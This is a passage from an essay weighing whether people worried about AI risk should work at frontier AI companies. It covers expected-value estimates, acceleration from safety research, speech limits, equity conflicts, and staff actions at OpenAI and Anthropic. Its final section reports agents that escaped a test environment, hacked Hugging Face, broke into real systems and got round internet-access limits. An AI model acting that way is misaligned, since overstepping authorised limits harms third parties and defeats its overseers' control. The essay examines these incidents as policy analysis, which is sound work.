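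The vagueness of the general argument also makes it easy for a company to move someone who relies on it into a different role. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles instead. Someone who wants to secure model weights has a reason to refuse, but someone who only wants to be inside the company doesn't, because the general argument supports the second job as well as the first. She could go from safety research to product engineering to making larger training runs possible, and still believe at each step that the company is better for having her.

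This is part of why 80,000 Hours gives cautious advice. Its staff say that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a role there, though it can be a bonus for someone who plans to do good in other ways. They think an employee can become part of the organisation's conscience, especially at a smaller company, but they expect that complaints, whistleblowing and resignations often won't make a difference and could backfire. For example, someone who argues badly about catastrophic risk might convince colleagues that the case for caution is weak.

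This seems right as a rule for choosing jobs. If a person turns out to have no influence on the company's culture, she loses little as long as her task was useful. If it wasn't, that influence was the only benefit the job could have had, and she has still spent a year mostly helping the company go faster.

### Small chances and unknown threats

Defenders of the general argument can accept much of this and reply that one person's effect can be small and still worthwhile. A reader who disagreed with Rogero pointed out that groups consist of people, whose beliefs help determine what the group does. The reader added that if companies have a 20% chance of building superintelligence safely, raising it to 20.01% would be an incredible accomplishment for one person.

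Another reader replied with a calculation that gave the companies a 20% chance of solving alignment and nonprofit researchers, given enough time, an 80% chance. If either success would be enough and the two are independent, both fail 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2), so the chance of a good outcome is 84%. Raising the companies' chance by 0.01 points helps only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail, so it adds 0.002 points. But if the new employee also speeds up AI, the nonprofits have less time. Lowering their chance by just 0.0025 points would cancel the whole gain, because it does harm in the 80% of cases where the companies fail. The first reader thought the example made the nonprofits' prospects unrealistically good, and if it does, the employee looks better, but the example still shows that a very small harm can cancel a very small benefit.

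A similar estimate is possible for presence alone. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, and replacing an entirely unconcerned workforce with an entirely concerned one would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If everyone had equal influence, each person would account for 0.0025 points, almost as much as the first estimate for the monitoring job. If the top forty people had half the influence, each of the others would account for about 0.0013 points, which would still be worth having.

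So the general argument can't be dismissed just because one employee is a small part of a large company. The weak part of the estimate is the ten points, which nobody has measured. The evidence from Anthropic suggests that a very worried workforce may have much more effect on how a company builds AI than on whether it builds it. Influence also may not grow evenly with the number of worried employees. The first few hundred might change nothing until enough others join them to stop the work, or the first ten might have most of the effect.

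The other reply is that nobody knows which threat will matter, so it is useful to have capable people in place who can work on whatever comes up. Carlini's experience with Mythos supports this a little, since he had prepared for a different problem. MacAskill similarly argues that people should expect new evidence over thirty years about which causes are most important, so a flexible career is worth more than one tied to today's best guess. But he uses this to argue for earning money and donating it, because a donor can switch causes far more easily than a worker can.

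An employee can move from one team to another in a month, while a nonprofit that studies one kind of failure may need a year to change direction. But she can only turn to problems that somebody inside a company can do something about. If the urgent need turns out to be a treaty, she can do little to help from there. Being inside is also not enough by itself. Carlini was useful because he had a rare skill and early access to Mythos, and a concerned accountant at the company in February 2026 could have done nothing about the model.

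### Whether staff would push in a good direction

Influence is only useful if people use it well. In a 2025 debate about whether Anthropic deserves trust, one commenter thought that people in AI safety often hold strong and rather arbitrary opinions about which actions would be terrible, and that it had sometimes been good that staff didn't put much pressure on Anthropic's leaders. Asked for an example, the commenter said it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed forward the capabilities of the strongest models, and that more resistance from staff would probably have made the world worse.

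Many people worried about AI would reject that example. But the commenter was also critical of the leadership, describing it as far less worried about misalignment and more likely to keep building when the evidence is ambiguous. So even someone who expects the leaders to make serious mistakes can doubt that their staff would correct the right ones. Most concerned employees are busy with their jobs and would need much more time to second-guess the company on, say, a state bill. The commenter suggested that they might do better to leave the judgement to someone with less of a conflict of interest, who could do the research once for all of them. Another participant thought this let staff off too lightly, arguing that they have a voice and much of the relevant information, and are obliged to object if their leaders lobby against regulation.

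Concerned employees may also work against each other. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly arguing about whether to keep future models internal permanently. Someone who fears that criminals will misuse a model has a good reason to want it kept internal, while someone who fears that a few executives will seize power has a good reason to object to those executives keeping the strongest model to themselves. If the company hires both people, their pressure on this decision cancels out.

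In the most dramatic case of staff acting together, they were not trying to make their company more cautious. In autumn 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly being dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, Altman regained control, and new directors replaced the board. 80,000 Hours thinks the episode casts doubt on whether OpenAI's leadership or structure would reliably put safety first. People still disagree about whether the board was right to fire him, but the episode shows that employees can overturn a decision about who runs a frontier developer, and that they may use this power against the body meant to restrain its leaders.

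One proposal to guard against a repeat is for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tell staff that he wouldn't manoeuvre aggressively against the board if it tried to remove him, and that they shouldn't help anyone undermine the board's power. The reasoning is that much of his power comes from employees' loyalty. If that is right, a concerned employee might do the most good by refusing to join a revolt. She would need to understand the company's governance well enough to decide, perhaps within a weekend, which side to refuse.

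### Naming the decision

Much of the general argument is stronger when the person says which decision she hopes to affect, who makes it and how many people she would need. Suppose a panel of seven reviews each new model, and four objections delay the release. The engineer has a job offer that includes a seat on this panel. She expects to object to a particular release, and the person who would otherwise have the seat wouldn't object. Her vote changes the result only if exactly three of the other six object. If each of them objects independently with probability *q*, the chance of this is 20*q*³(1 − *q*)³.

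| Chance that each other member objects (*q*) | Chance that her vote decides |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 31.3% |
| 90% | 1.5% |

Her vote matters most when her colleagues are undecided. She will lose six to one if the rest of the panel never objects, and a panel of very worried people will delay the release even without her vote. If she hopes to influence a company by voting, this is a reason not to join the least concerned one just because it has the fewest concerned people.

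Persuasion could matter more than the vote. At *q* = 30%, the release is delayed 7% of the time without her and 26% of the time with her vote. If her arguments also raise the other members' chance of objecting to 40%, this rises to 46%. An engineer who isn't on the panel may still persuade two of its members over lunch, particularly if she has found something worrying in the model. If the chief executive ignores the panel half the time, all of these effects halve.

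Naming the panel brings the case for joining close to a specific argument. The case now includes a task, reviewing releases, and a reason why only an insider can do it. It still needs a threat, so that the engineer knows what she would object to. She can also check whether the case still holds, because she loses her reason for staying if the company dissolves the panel or gives her seat to somebody else.

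Joint action can become specific in the same way. If thirty people keep the training clusters running, and ten of them agree in advance to refuse work on any run that skips a certain safety test, an eleventh member adds another definite refusal. Because the agreement sets a number and a condition, the managers know what would happen and the members know when to act. A worried recruiter adds nothing to that group, though she might be able to hire people who would join it.

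A plan to change opinions is harder to make specific, but the engineer can at least name the people she hopes to convince and the evidence that might convince them. If she can't name anyone with authority whose mind she might change, she is relying on beliefs to spread through the company by themselves.

A researcher who joins a company to be present for unforeseen decisions can't make her plan fully specific, because nobody can name those decisions in advance. She can still choose a position where such decisions tend to arise, such as a team that tests models before release, and bring a skill that would be useful there. After a year, she could list the important decisions she learned about before they were final. If the list is empty, she has little reason to think she will be present for the next one.

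## What joining may cost: faster AI development, silence and changed beliefs

A researcher may need a year inside a frontier developer to find out whether she has any influence on its decisions. Even if she has none, her work during that year may make the company's models more useful, and her reputation may make the company look safer than it is. Her contract may also limit what she can say in public, and her shares and colleagues may change what she believes.

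### How safety research can speed up AI

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers from a model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training rewards the first model for answers that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards aligning AI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) wrote that he had expected it to work poorly where people can't judge the consequences of a model's actions. But he thought researchers had to build the simple version before they could study its failures or persuade anyone else to study them.

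By 2019 his colleagues had applied the method to language models, and after a follow-up study some of the team began building it into products. A model that does what its user asks is easier to sell, and sales and publicity attract investment that pays for bigger models.

In the comments on Christiano's post, a critic argued that RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and its predecessor, GPT-3. The critic thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had about the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. He thought ChatGPT caused a stir mainly because people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved, and that they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 anyway.

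Christiano's and the critic's estimates moved closer once they compared figures. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was 2–5% of it, a figure Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks. The critic later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's badly behaved chatbot, as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF were much worse. That would be good evidence if Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, but this was an outsider's guess.

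Christiano thinks a better argument against the work is that people motivated by safety helped train language models in the first place. Dario Amodei, who was Christiano's manager at the time, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to discuss human values with people. So a safety project gave OpenAI a reason to build larger models.

Christiano also argues that others would have developed RLHF eventually, and that holding it back would have made later progress more abrupt, because people would have underestimated AI for longer. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls it dangerous to argue that others will soon do the same thing anyway, and maintains that a merely plausible argument for advancing capabilities isn't enough. A researcher who builds something a year before others would have brings it forward by only a year,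 but any race that starts early as a result will continue after the others catch up.

Research can help alignment more than it helps capabilities and still leave too little time to solve alignment. *A note about differential technological development* shows this with a simple model in which the scarce resource is serial time, meaning time for steps that have to follow one another. In the note's example, powerful AI is 26 years away. Suppose alignment needs 25 years of such steps, and a project completes three years' worth of other alignment work, which people could have done alongside those steps, but brings AI forward by two years. The project has advanced alignment more than capabilities, but only 24 years remain for the 25 years of steps.

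### Ellen's four reasons and Rogero's version

Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, gave four reasons for safety researchers to stay away from frontier developers:

- They can't catch up, because other engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world.
- Their findings help the company build and sell more capable systems. Even a warning about a dangerous capability can give a colleague the idea of building it.
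- Competition changes the company's plans, and managers can tell researchers to do work they never signed up for.
- A visible safety team helps the company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to customers.

If Ellen is right that safety researchers can't catch up, their work has little benefit to weigh against the other three problems. A reader who thinks they can make progress should weigh that progress against those problems, which may be worse in some jobs than in others.

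Benjamin Hilton, then at 80,000 Hours, replied to Ellen that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, even in roles outside safety. The August 2024 edition of 80,000 Hours' review is more cautious about those roles, which brings it closer to Ellen's view.

Rogero argues that a company doesn't need to move safety staff onto capabilities work, because most of their safety work already "enables or excuses continued scaling". For example, some plans for supervising advanced AI rely on building AI systems that match human researchers while alignment is still unsolved. Engineers can use a test of dangerous capabilities as a target for improving the product. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might show them how to make the model more efficient. 80,000 Hours accepts that alignment research can speed up AI, but guesses that a lot of this research reduces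 risk on balance.

### How much acceleration cancels the benefit

In the calculation by a reader of Rogero's post, a new employee who raises the companies' chance of solving alignment by 0.01 percentage points does net harm if she lowers the nonprofits' chance by more than 0.0025 points. That figure depends on several assumptions:

- One solution is enough, whoever finds it.
- The two groups succeed or fail independently.
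- Companies will use a solution that a nonprofit finds.
- Faster development takes time away from the nonprofits but not from the companies' own safety teams.

Let *c* be the companies' chance, 20% in the example, and *n* the nonprofits' chance if they get enough time, 80%. The gain and the harm are equal when

fall in *n* = 0.01 × (1 − *n*)/(1 − *c*) = 0.01 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.0025 points.

If AI arriving a year sooner would lower the nonprofits' chance by four points, a loss of 0.0025 points is equivalent to AI arriving about five hours sooner. The table keeps *c* at 20% and varies the assumptions about the nonprofits.

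| Nonprofits' chance of a solution | Chance that companies use it | Fall in *n* that cancels the benefit | Equivalent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 0.0025 points | 5 hours |
| 50% | 100% | 0.0063 points | 14 hours |
| 20% | 100% | 0.0100 points | 22 hours |
| 80% | 50% | 0.0150 points | 33 hours |

The companies' own chance, *c*, has little effect on the result. If it were 5% or 40%, the original figure would be 0.0021 or 0.0033 points. The result depends much more on the assumptions that the nonprofits will probably succeed and that companies will certainly use what the nonprofits find. The first assumption also includes the condition "given enough time", and the nonprofits may not get that time even if the researcher stays out.

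One reader of Rogero's post thought that alignment work done outside AI companies would go to waste unless the companies employed alignment researchers who could apply it. Rogero replied that capabilities staff could probably apply it if outsiders wrote a reliable manual. But a real solution may need a lot of adapting to each model, and Shah's account of how hard it is to change Gemini suggests that someone inside the company would have to do that work.

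The reader's example also leaves open how much one person speeds up AI. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days, and that he was among the hundred people who accelerated the field most, though not among the top ten. If he brought it forward by three days, a safety researcher with a tenth of his effect brings it forward by about seven hours. She does net harm under the assumptions in the first row of the table, but not under those in the other rows. A researcher with a hundredth of his effect brings it forward by 43 minutes and does net good in every row.

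These figures assume she raises the companies' chance by 0.01 points. If she raised it by a tenth as much, speeding up AI development by half an hour would cancel the benefit in the first row. The companies' own safety teams would lose time too, so her joining looks somewhat worse than the table shows.

### Which safety jobs add speed

Christiano's general reply is that safety researchers add little to overall progress, because they are a small part of the field and aren't trying to accelerate it. This is probably true of most of them, but Christiano himself is the best example of an exception. He couldn't have known in 2017 how large a business would grow out of his research.

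How much a job speeds up AI development also depends on the kind of work. 80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models on more data speeds it up most, and that work done after training, such as adapting a model for a particular use, contributes less. It adds that some jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk may even slow AI down. For example, a security engineer who requires two people to approve every change to a training run slows her colleagues down a little.

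The hypothetical job of building a monitor for AI agents is harder to classify. A monitor that blocks sabotage might also persuade managers to give the agents work they would otherwise have kept for people. If the company would have handed over that work anyway, the monitor makes the handover safer without speeding up AI development much. If the company was waiting for a good monitor, the researcher has removed its reason to wait. Her work therefore speeds up development most at a cautious company, which is also where it is most likely to be adopted.

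### Apparent endorsement

Most people can't inspect how a company trains its models, so they look at who works there. If a politician hears that a respected safety researcher has joined a company, he may take it as a sign that the company has the danger under control, even though she may have joined because she thinks it doesn't.

Organisations that recommend jobs can add to this impression. Ellen complained that the 80,000 Hours job board described jobs as "handpicked" for tackling pressing problems when they included IT support and prompt engineering. He also objected that readers could go straight to the application without seeing a warning. The staff removed one of the jobs he had flagged. Ellen would like worried people to refuse these jobs together, so that the public could see they didn't condone the race. A joint refusal would send a much clearer signal than one person's refusal,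 but it would leave the companies without many of the people who understand the risks.

A researcher can reduce the false impression by saying what she thinks. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he published his double-digit estimate of the risk to humanity's future and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He said he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical Anthropic employee and wouldn't feel obliged to defend the company. He also acknowledged that his move was a limited endorsement, since he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors.

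Few people will read an essay that long, and somebody who sees only his name on Claude's constitution won't know what the essay says. A short public statement reaches more people. One reader asked why Carlsmith hadn't signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. Carlsmith said he supported the right kind of global ban but wanted to think more about requiring public support.

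### Limits on speech

An employee learns things she can't publish. She must keep the company's secrets, review rules may require approval for her papers and posts, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids her from criticizing the company even after she leaves. Before May 2024, OpenAI used money to get departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which also barred them from revealing that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the practice.

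In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal. An engineer who thinks her company is training a dangerous model may therefore not be protected if she reports it.

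A bill in the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would close part of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed up its passage in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect current and former employees and contractors from retaliation in two main cases:

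- They report a weakness that could let someone steal or hack AI technology.
- They report that a company has broken a federal law on AI, or has failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety.

A researcher who reported that her company had ignored a failed safety test would probably qualify, but one who wrote that the whole industry should stop might not, because she wouldn't be describing a specific failure. State and European laws may also protect her, and a lawyer could tell her which apply where she works. If she joined a US government body, an existing law from 1989 would protect her for exposing illegality, waste or corruption there.

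Formal protection may not help a researcher much if she can't prove why she lost her job. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said her departure had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that this discourages everyone who still works there.

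Employees have more bargaining power before they sign a contract. Carlsmith spent a lot of time negotiating his terms with Anthropic. The company has to approve what he writes about his own work there. He can publish anything else, including his views on AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the company's communications staff informally updated. These terms are generous, and a less well-known applicant may not get them. But they still let Anthropic control what he says about his work there, the subject on which he has the most inside knowledge.

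Besides formal rules, Carlsmith expects some informal social pressure, closer public scrutiny of what he writes, and less time to write it. How much silence matters depends on the job. A security engineer can protect a model's weights without writing publicly, but a researcher who joined to give the public evidence of danger loses her reason for being there if the company can block publication.

### Money, colleagues and belief

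Suppose a researcher owns $3 million of her company's shares, and delaying a model would lower their value by 5%. A delay she recommended would then cost her $150,000. If she is also due to receive $400,000 of shares in each of the next two years, she would give up $800,000 by resigning today. 80,000 Hours reports that pay at these companies often rewards people for staying, at least for the first few years, and that some employees don't leave as soon as they think they should. Governments and independent evaluators may also hesitate to hire a former employee who still has a stake in the company.

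Readers of Carlsmith's essay argued over whether he should accept shares. One called refusing them a basic precaution for someone who might conclude that a model is unsafe to train or release. An Anthropic employee replied that when he argues for things that would cost the company money, he doesn't notice his shares affecting him. Another reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for now, because the money could support charities, his family and his own freedom to change jobs, and to consider giving them up later.

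Promising shares to charity doesn't remove the conflict. One Anthropic employee said that relatively early staff can get a three-to-one match on donations of up to half their shares. Suppose someone with $1 million in shares pledges half, and the match is also in shares. Her charities would receive shares worth $2 million. If the price halves, she loses $250,000 on the shares she keeps, while the charities lose $1 million. The pledge may give someone who cares a lot about those charities a stronger reason to want the company to succeed.

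One reader suggested that owning shares can also help a safety researcher inside the company, because colleagues may listen more to a call for caution from someone who will lose money along with them. Outsiders are more likely to see the shares as a reason to doubt her.

A researcher's colleagues may change her mind more than money does. One Anthropic employee dismissed the influence of his shares, but thought that his social surroundings, his secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of being in the know did bias him. 80,000 Hours warns applicants that their views may drift in this way, but thinks a complete reversal is unlikely because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks.

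This evidence is mostly testimony, and people are bad at recognizing their own biases. Some of it is very weak. Ellen illustrates the effect of long hours with one safety researcher who offered to read his work and never got back to him, which could happen anywhere. Marks says that Anthropic's more senior staff are more worried, which suggests that long service doesn't always make people complacent, though less worried staff might just be less likely to become senior.

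A better test would be to ask people for their risk estimates before they join and again two years later, and compare any change with that among equally worried people who turned down similar offers. Without the comparison group, a fall in worry could reflect progress in AI safety that outsiders had noticed too. Carlsmith published his main views before joining, so readers can at least see whether they change. He didn't promise to resist all change, because his colleagues might turn out to be right.

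### The costs for someone without a task

These downsides count against both the argument from a specific threat and the argument from general presence. Someone who relies on the general argument has less benefit to weigh against them, and some of the downsides reduce that benefit. Her contribution is her concern and her willingness to act on it, so it disappears if she becomes less worried or stops speaking up.

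Suppose a worried engineer who makes training runs cheaper has a 10% chance each year of losing her concern, and half of those who remain concerned feel free to speak. After five years, the chance that she is both concerned and outspoken is 0.9⁵ × 0.5, or about 30%. If her presence originally reduced risk by 0.0025 points, as in the earlier estimate for a company of 4,000 people, it now reduces risk by about 0.0007 points. She still makes training runs cheaper, and has probably become better at it.

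A security engineer who stops worrying about AI risk after five years still leaves behind servers that are harder to steal from. Changed beliefs can do more harm in specific jobs that depend on judgement. If an evaluator decides whether a model is safe to release, owning shares in the company or feeling loyal to it could bias her decision without anyone noticing. She needs to guard against changed beliefs almost as much as an engineer who joined to be a concerned presence.

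### Precautions

80,000 Hours advises employees to have friends whose incomes don't depend on the company's success, to stay in touch with people working on AI risk elsewhere, and to notice if their role changes. Some researchers may be able to spend part of their working time with an outside safety group. Employees should also avoid commitments that would make it hard to quit. Carlsmith plans to keep his finances comfortable even if he leaves Anthropic and its shares lose their value. The researcher with three offers could do this by living on the salary the nonprofit offered her and saving the rest.

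80,000 Hours tells people to be ready to leave and to keep asking whether they could, but it doesn't tell them to write down in advance what would make them leave. Carlsmith came closer by saying that being unable to do the public writing he wants would be a strong reason to leave.

Conditions for leaving are easy to write for extreme cases. Karnofsky said in his podcast interview that he wouldn't want to be part of a project whose AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. He found it much harder to say what he would do if the AI might be dangerous and nobody could tell. In that case, he thought, the decision about pausing should depend largely on what a pause would achieve. An employee can't turn that into a simple rule, but she can write rules about her own job. The researcher building the monitor might decide to leave if any of these things happened:

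- After 18 months, the company still hasn't switched the monitor on.
- Her manager moves her to product work for more than three months.
- The company stops her from reporting a serious failure to an outside body that is entitled to know.

She could give the list to a friend at the nonprofit and ask him to go through it with her every six months, because by the time one of the conditions is met, she may have thought of a good reason to ignore it.

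## What happened when safety staff tried to influence their employers

A written list of conditions might have helped Daniel Kokotajlo leave OpenAI sooner. He joined in 2022 and left in April 2024. In an interview for Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), he said he had probably made a positive difference there and didn't regret joining. But he had started to think about leaving before the November 2023 board crisis, and wished he had gone then.

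His is one of several cases in which safety staff tried to change what a frontier developer did. We can usually find out what they wanted and what the company did next, but it is much harder to tell whether they influenced the decision. If a company pauses training after its AI agents break into somebody else's computers, the safety team may have argued for the pause, but the break-in or the headlines may have frightened the chief executive into it anyway.

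### OpenAI's board and the superalignment team

For a few months in 2023, safety researchers at OpenAI had an ally with a vote on who led the company. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, sat on the nonprofit board and led the superalignment team with Jan Leike. The team was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than all humans combined. In November, Sutskever and three other directors dismissed the CEO, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

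The directors had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive, but the employees could quit and leave almost nobody to run the company. The employees had reasons to revolt besides any objection to caution. The directors had barely explained their decision, Microsoft had offered everyone a job, and many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Still, safety staff came out of the crisis weaker. Kokotajlo told Goldman that three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats, and that employees with the same focus were increasingly marginalised.

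In July 2023 OpenAI also publicly promised the superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. This was less generous than it sounds, because the amount was fixed while the company was growing fast. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power, promised 20 of them, and then tripled its total every year, the 20 units would be 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three.

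Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received what OpenAI promised. Leike resigned that month, saying that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company may have been short of chips after ChatGPT's success, and managers may have doubted that the research would work. Sutskever had also lost his influence in the board crisis. Whatever the reason, the promise had no public schedule, and nobody outside OpenAI could enforce it. A researcher who accepts a job because of promised resources should ask how much she will get in the first six months.

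Kokotajlo estimated that by August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were left. If a fifth of them normally left each year, about four would have gone by August, not fourteen, so ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain the departures. He thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI concentrated on products, though he couldn't speak for everyone who left. His count is one former employee's estimate, and it excludes people who worked on the safety of current models. Some superalignment researchers stayed at OpenAI and did similar work on other teams. Among those who left, the cofounder John Schulman went to Anthropic to work on alignment, so the field lost less safety research than OpenAI did.

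Kokotajlo also said that, as of 2022, he and his colleagues planned to test for long-term dangers, get companies to commit to a response if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and use those commitments as a template for laws. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024, he called it a betrayal of that plan. Part of the plan has since happened, with frontier developers publishing safety policies and California passing SB 53. Safety staff helped to create the policies that made such a law easier to write, but OpenAI's lobbying shows that they had little control over whether those policies were turned into law.

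In February 2026 OpenAI reportedly closed another team, called mission alignment. Outsiders can learn little from a closure like this unless they know whether the team's members continued the same work elsewhere in the company or had to drop it.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in the same month. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) describes the change as the removal of a pledge to halt development if the company fails to control the risks. The rewrite also introduced Anthropic's regular risk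 reports.

If worried employees could reliably protect a safety commitment, they should have been able to do it at Anthropic, where Marks says the most senior people are the most concerned. The change therefore counts against the general argument, but how much depends on what the staff wanted, and there is no public record of that. Under earlier versions of the policy, the chief executive and a designated officer proposed changes and the board approved them, so staff had no vote. Some employees may have fought the change and lost. Others may have supported it because they thought a company that stops alone lets a less careful one take the lead.

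Dario Amodei still gives a version of that reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is weaker than the old pledge because it depends on what the company's leaders believe at the time. By removing the pledge, Anthropic also removed a clear test for any employee who had planned to resign if the company broke it.

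### Asking the government and asking the employer

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow frontier AI development; they didn't ask any company to slow down.

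The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had more than 1,200 by the next day. Signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic. Both companies endorsed the letter. OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world may at some point need to pace AI development and that OpenAI hopes to contribute to government-led work.

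With signatories that senior, companies and staff were together asking a third party to solve a problem that each company says it can't solve alone, so the letter wasn't really a case of staff putting pressure on their employers. Endorsing it also required very little of the companies. Yet 267 people, almost a quarter of the first day's list as copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), signed anonymously, even though leaders of their own industry were signing too. They may have had private reasons, but this suggests that many employees would be slow to criticise their company openly.

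The letter's effects so far are modest. The White House has since agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help the two countries coordinate but doesn't slow AI development. Anthropic left its own pacing ideas out of a draft federal bill that leaked in the autumn. The head of its federal affairs team said some of these ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. Zvi quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. At the end of November, Amodei was still proposing an outline of such a law.

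There has been more progress on the technical tools. In November OpenAI published figures showing how its models' perplexity had improved over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure usually means a more capable model. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI called on other companies to publish their figures and proposed using the measure to set the pace of development. Mills attributes a proposal for industry-wide limits to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had signed the letter. He might have made the proposal without the letter, since he already had the authority. But Schulman, now at another company, had written beside his signature that he wanted the companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

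Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and Google staff made a request that would have been expensive for their employers to grant. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, and nearly a thousand of their employees signed an open letter urging them to resist, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

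Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, gathered more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative to a planned deal, as NDTV reports in *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). Google went ahead with the deal, and Turner resigned in July because, he said, it had no binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google says it still opposes both domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner and the employees who backed him may have helped preserve that stated policy, but they didn't get an enforceable contract term.

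The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic probably explains part of this. Google's leaders could see what might happen if they refused, and a petition from 250 people at a very large company is a minor problem by comparison. Anthropic did refuse, but an outsider can't tell whether it would have if its staff had been less worried.

Staff have had some success with smaller requests. 80,000 Hours says that OpenAI employees who publicly and privately raised concerns about the company's political activities got meaningful clarifications and commitments. It doesn't say what the commitments were, so their effect is hard to judge.

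### Why companies paused

In the summer and autumn of 2026, frontier developers paused some training, held back a model and delayed the start of another. Worried employees had wanted steps like these for years. They are the best evidence that a frontier company can slow down, but most of them followed events more alarming than a warning from the safety team.

| What the company did | What came before it |
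|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some model training in the summer | Its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face |
| OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in August | It found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking |
| Anthropic paused some tests and riskier kinds of training in the summer | Its models broke into real computer systems during tests |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September | An agent got round limits on its internet access |
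| OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |
| Anthropic delayed the training of its next model from November to January | No incident, by its own account |

In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman says the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI into the first of these pauses. Reports differ on which incident set off the September pause. The Press Trust of India described an agent that had slipped past internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

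After an incident, safety staff had to reconstruct what the agents did, decide which training to stop, and build the safeguards needed to restart it. Without competent people to do that, a company might pause for longer but learn less. This supports the specific-threat argument for joining. It doesn't show that worried employees caused the decision to pause, since a company with no worried employees would also have had to respond when its agents hacked another business.

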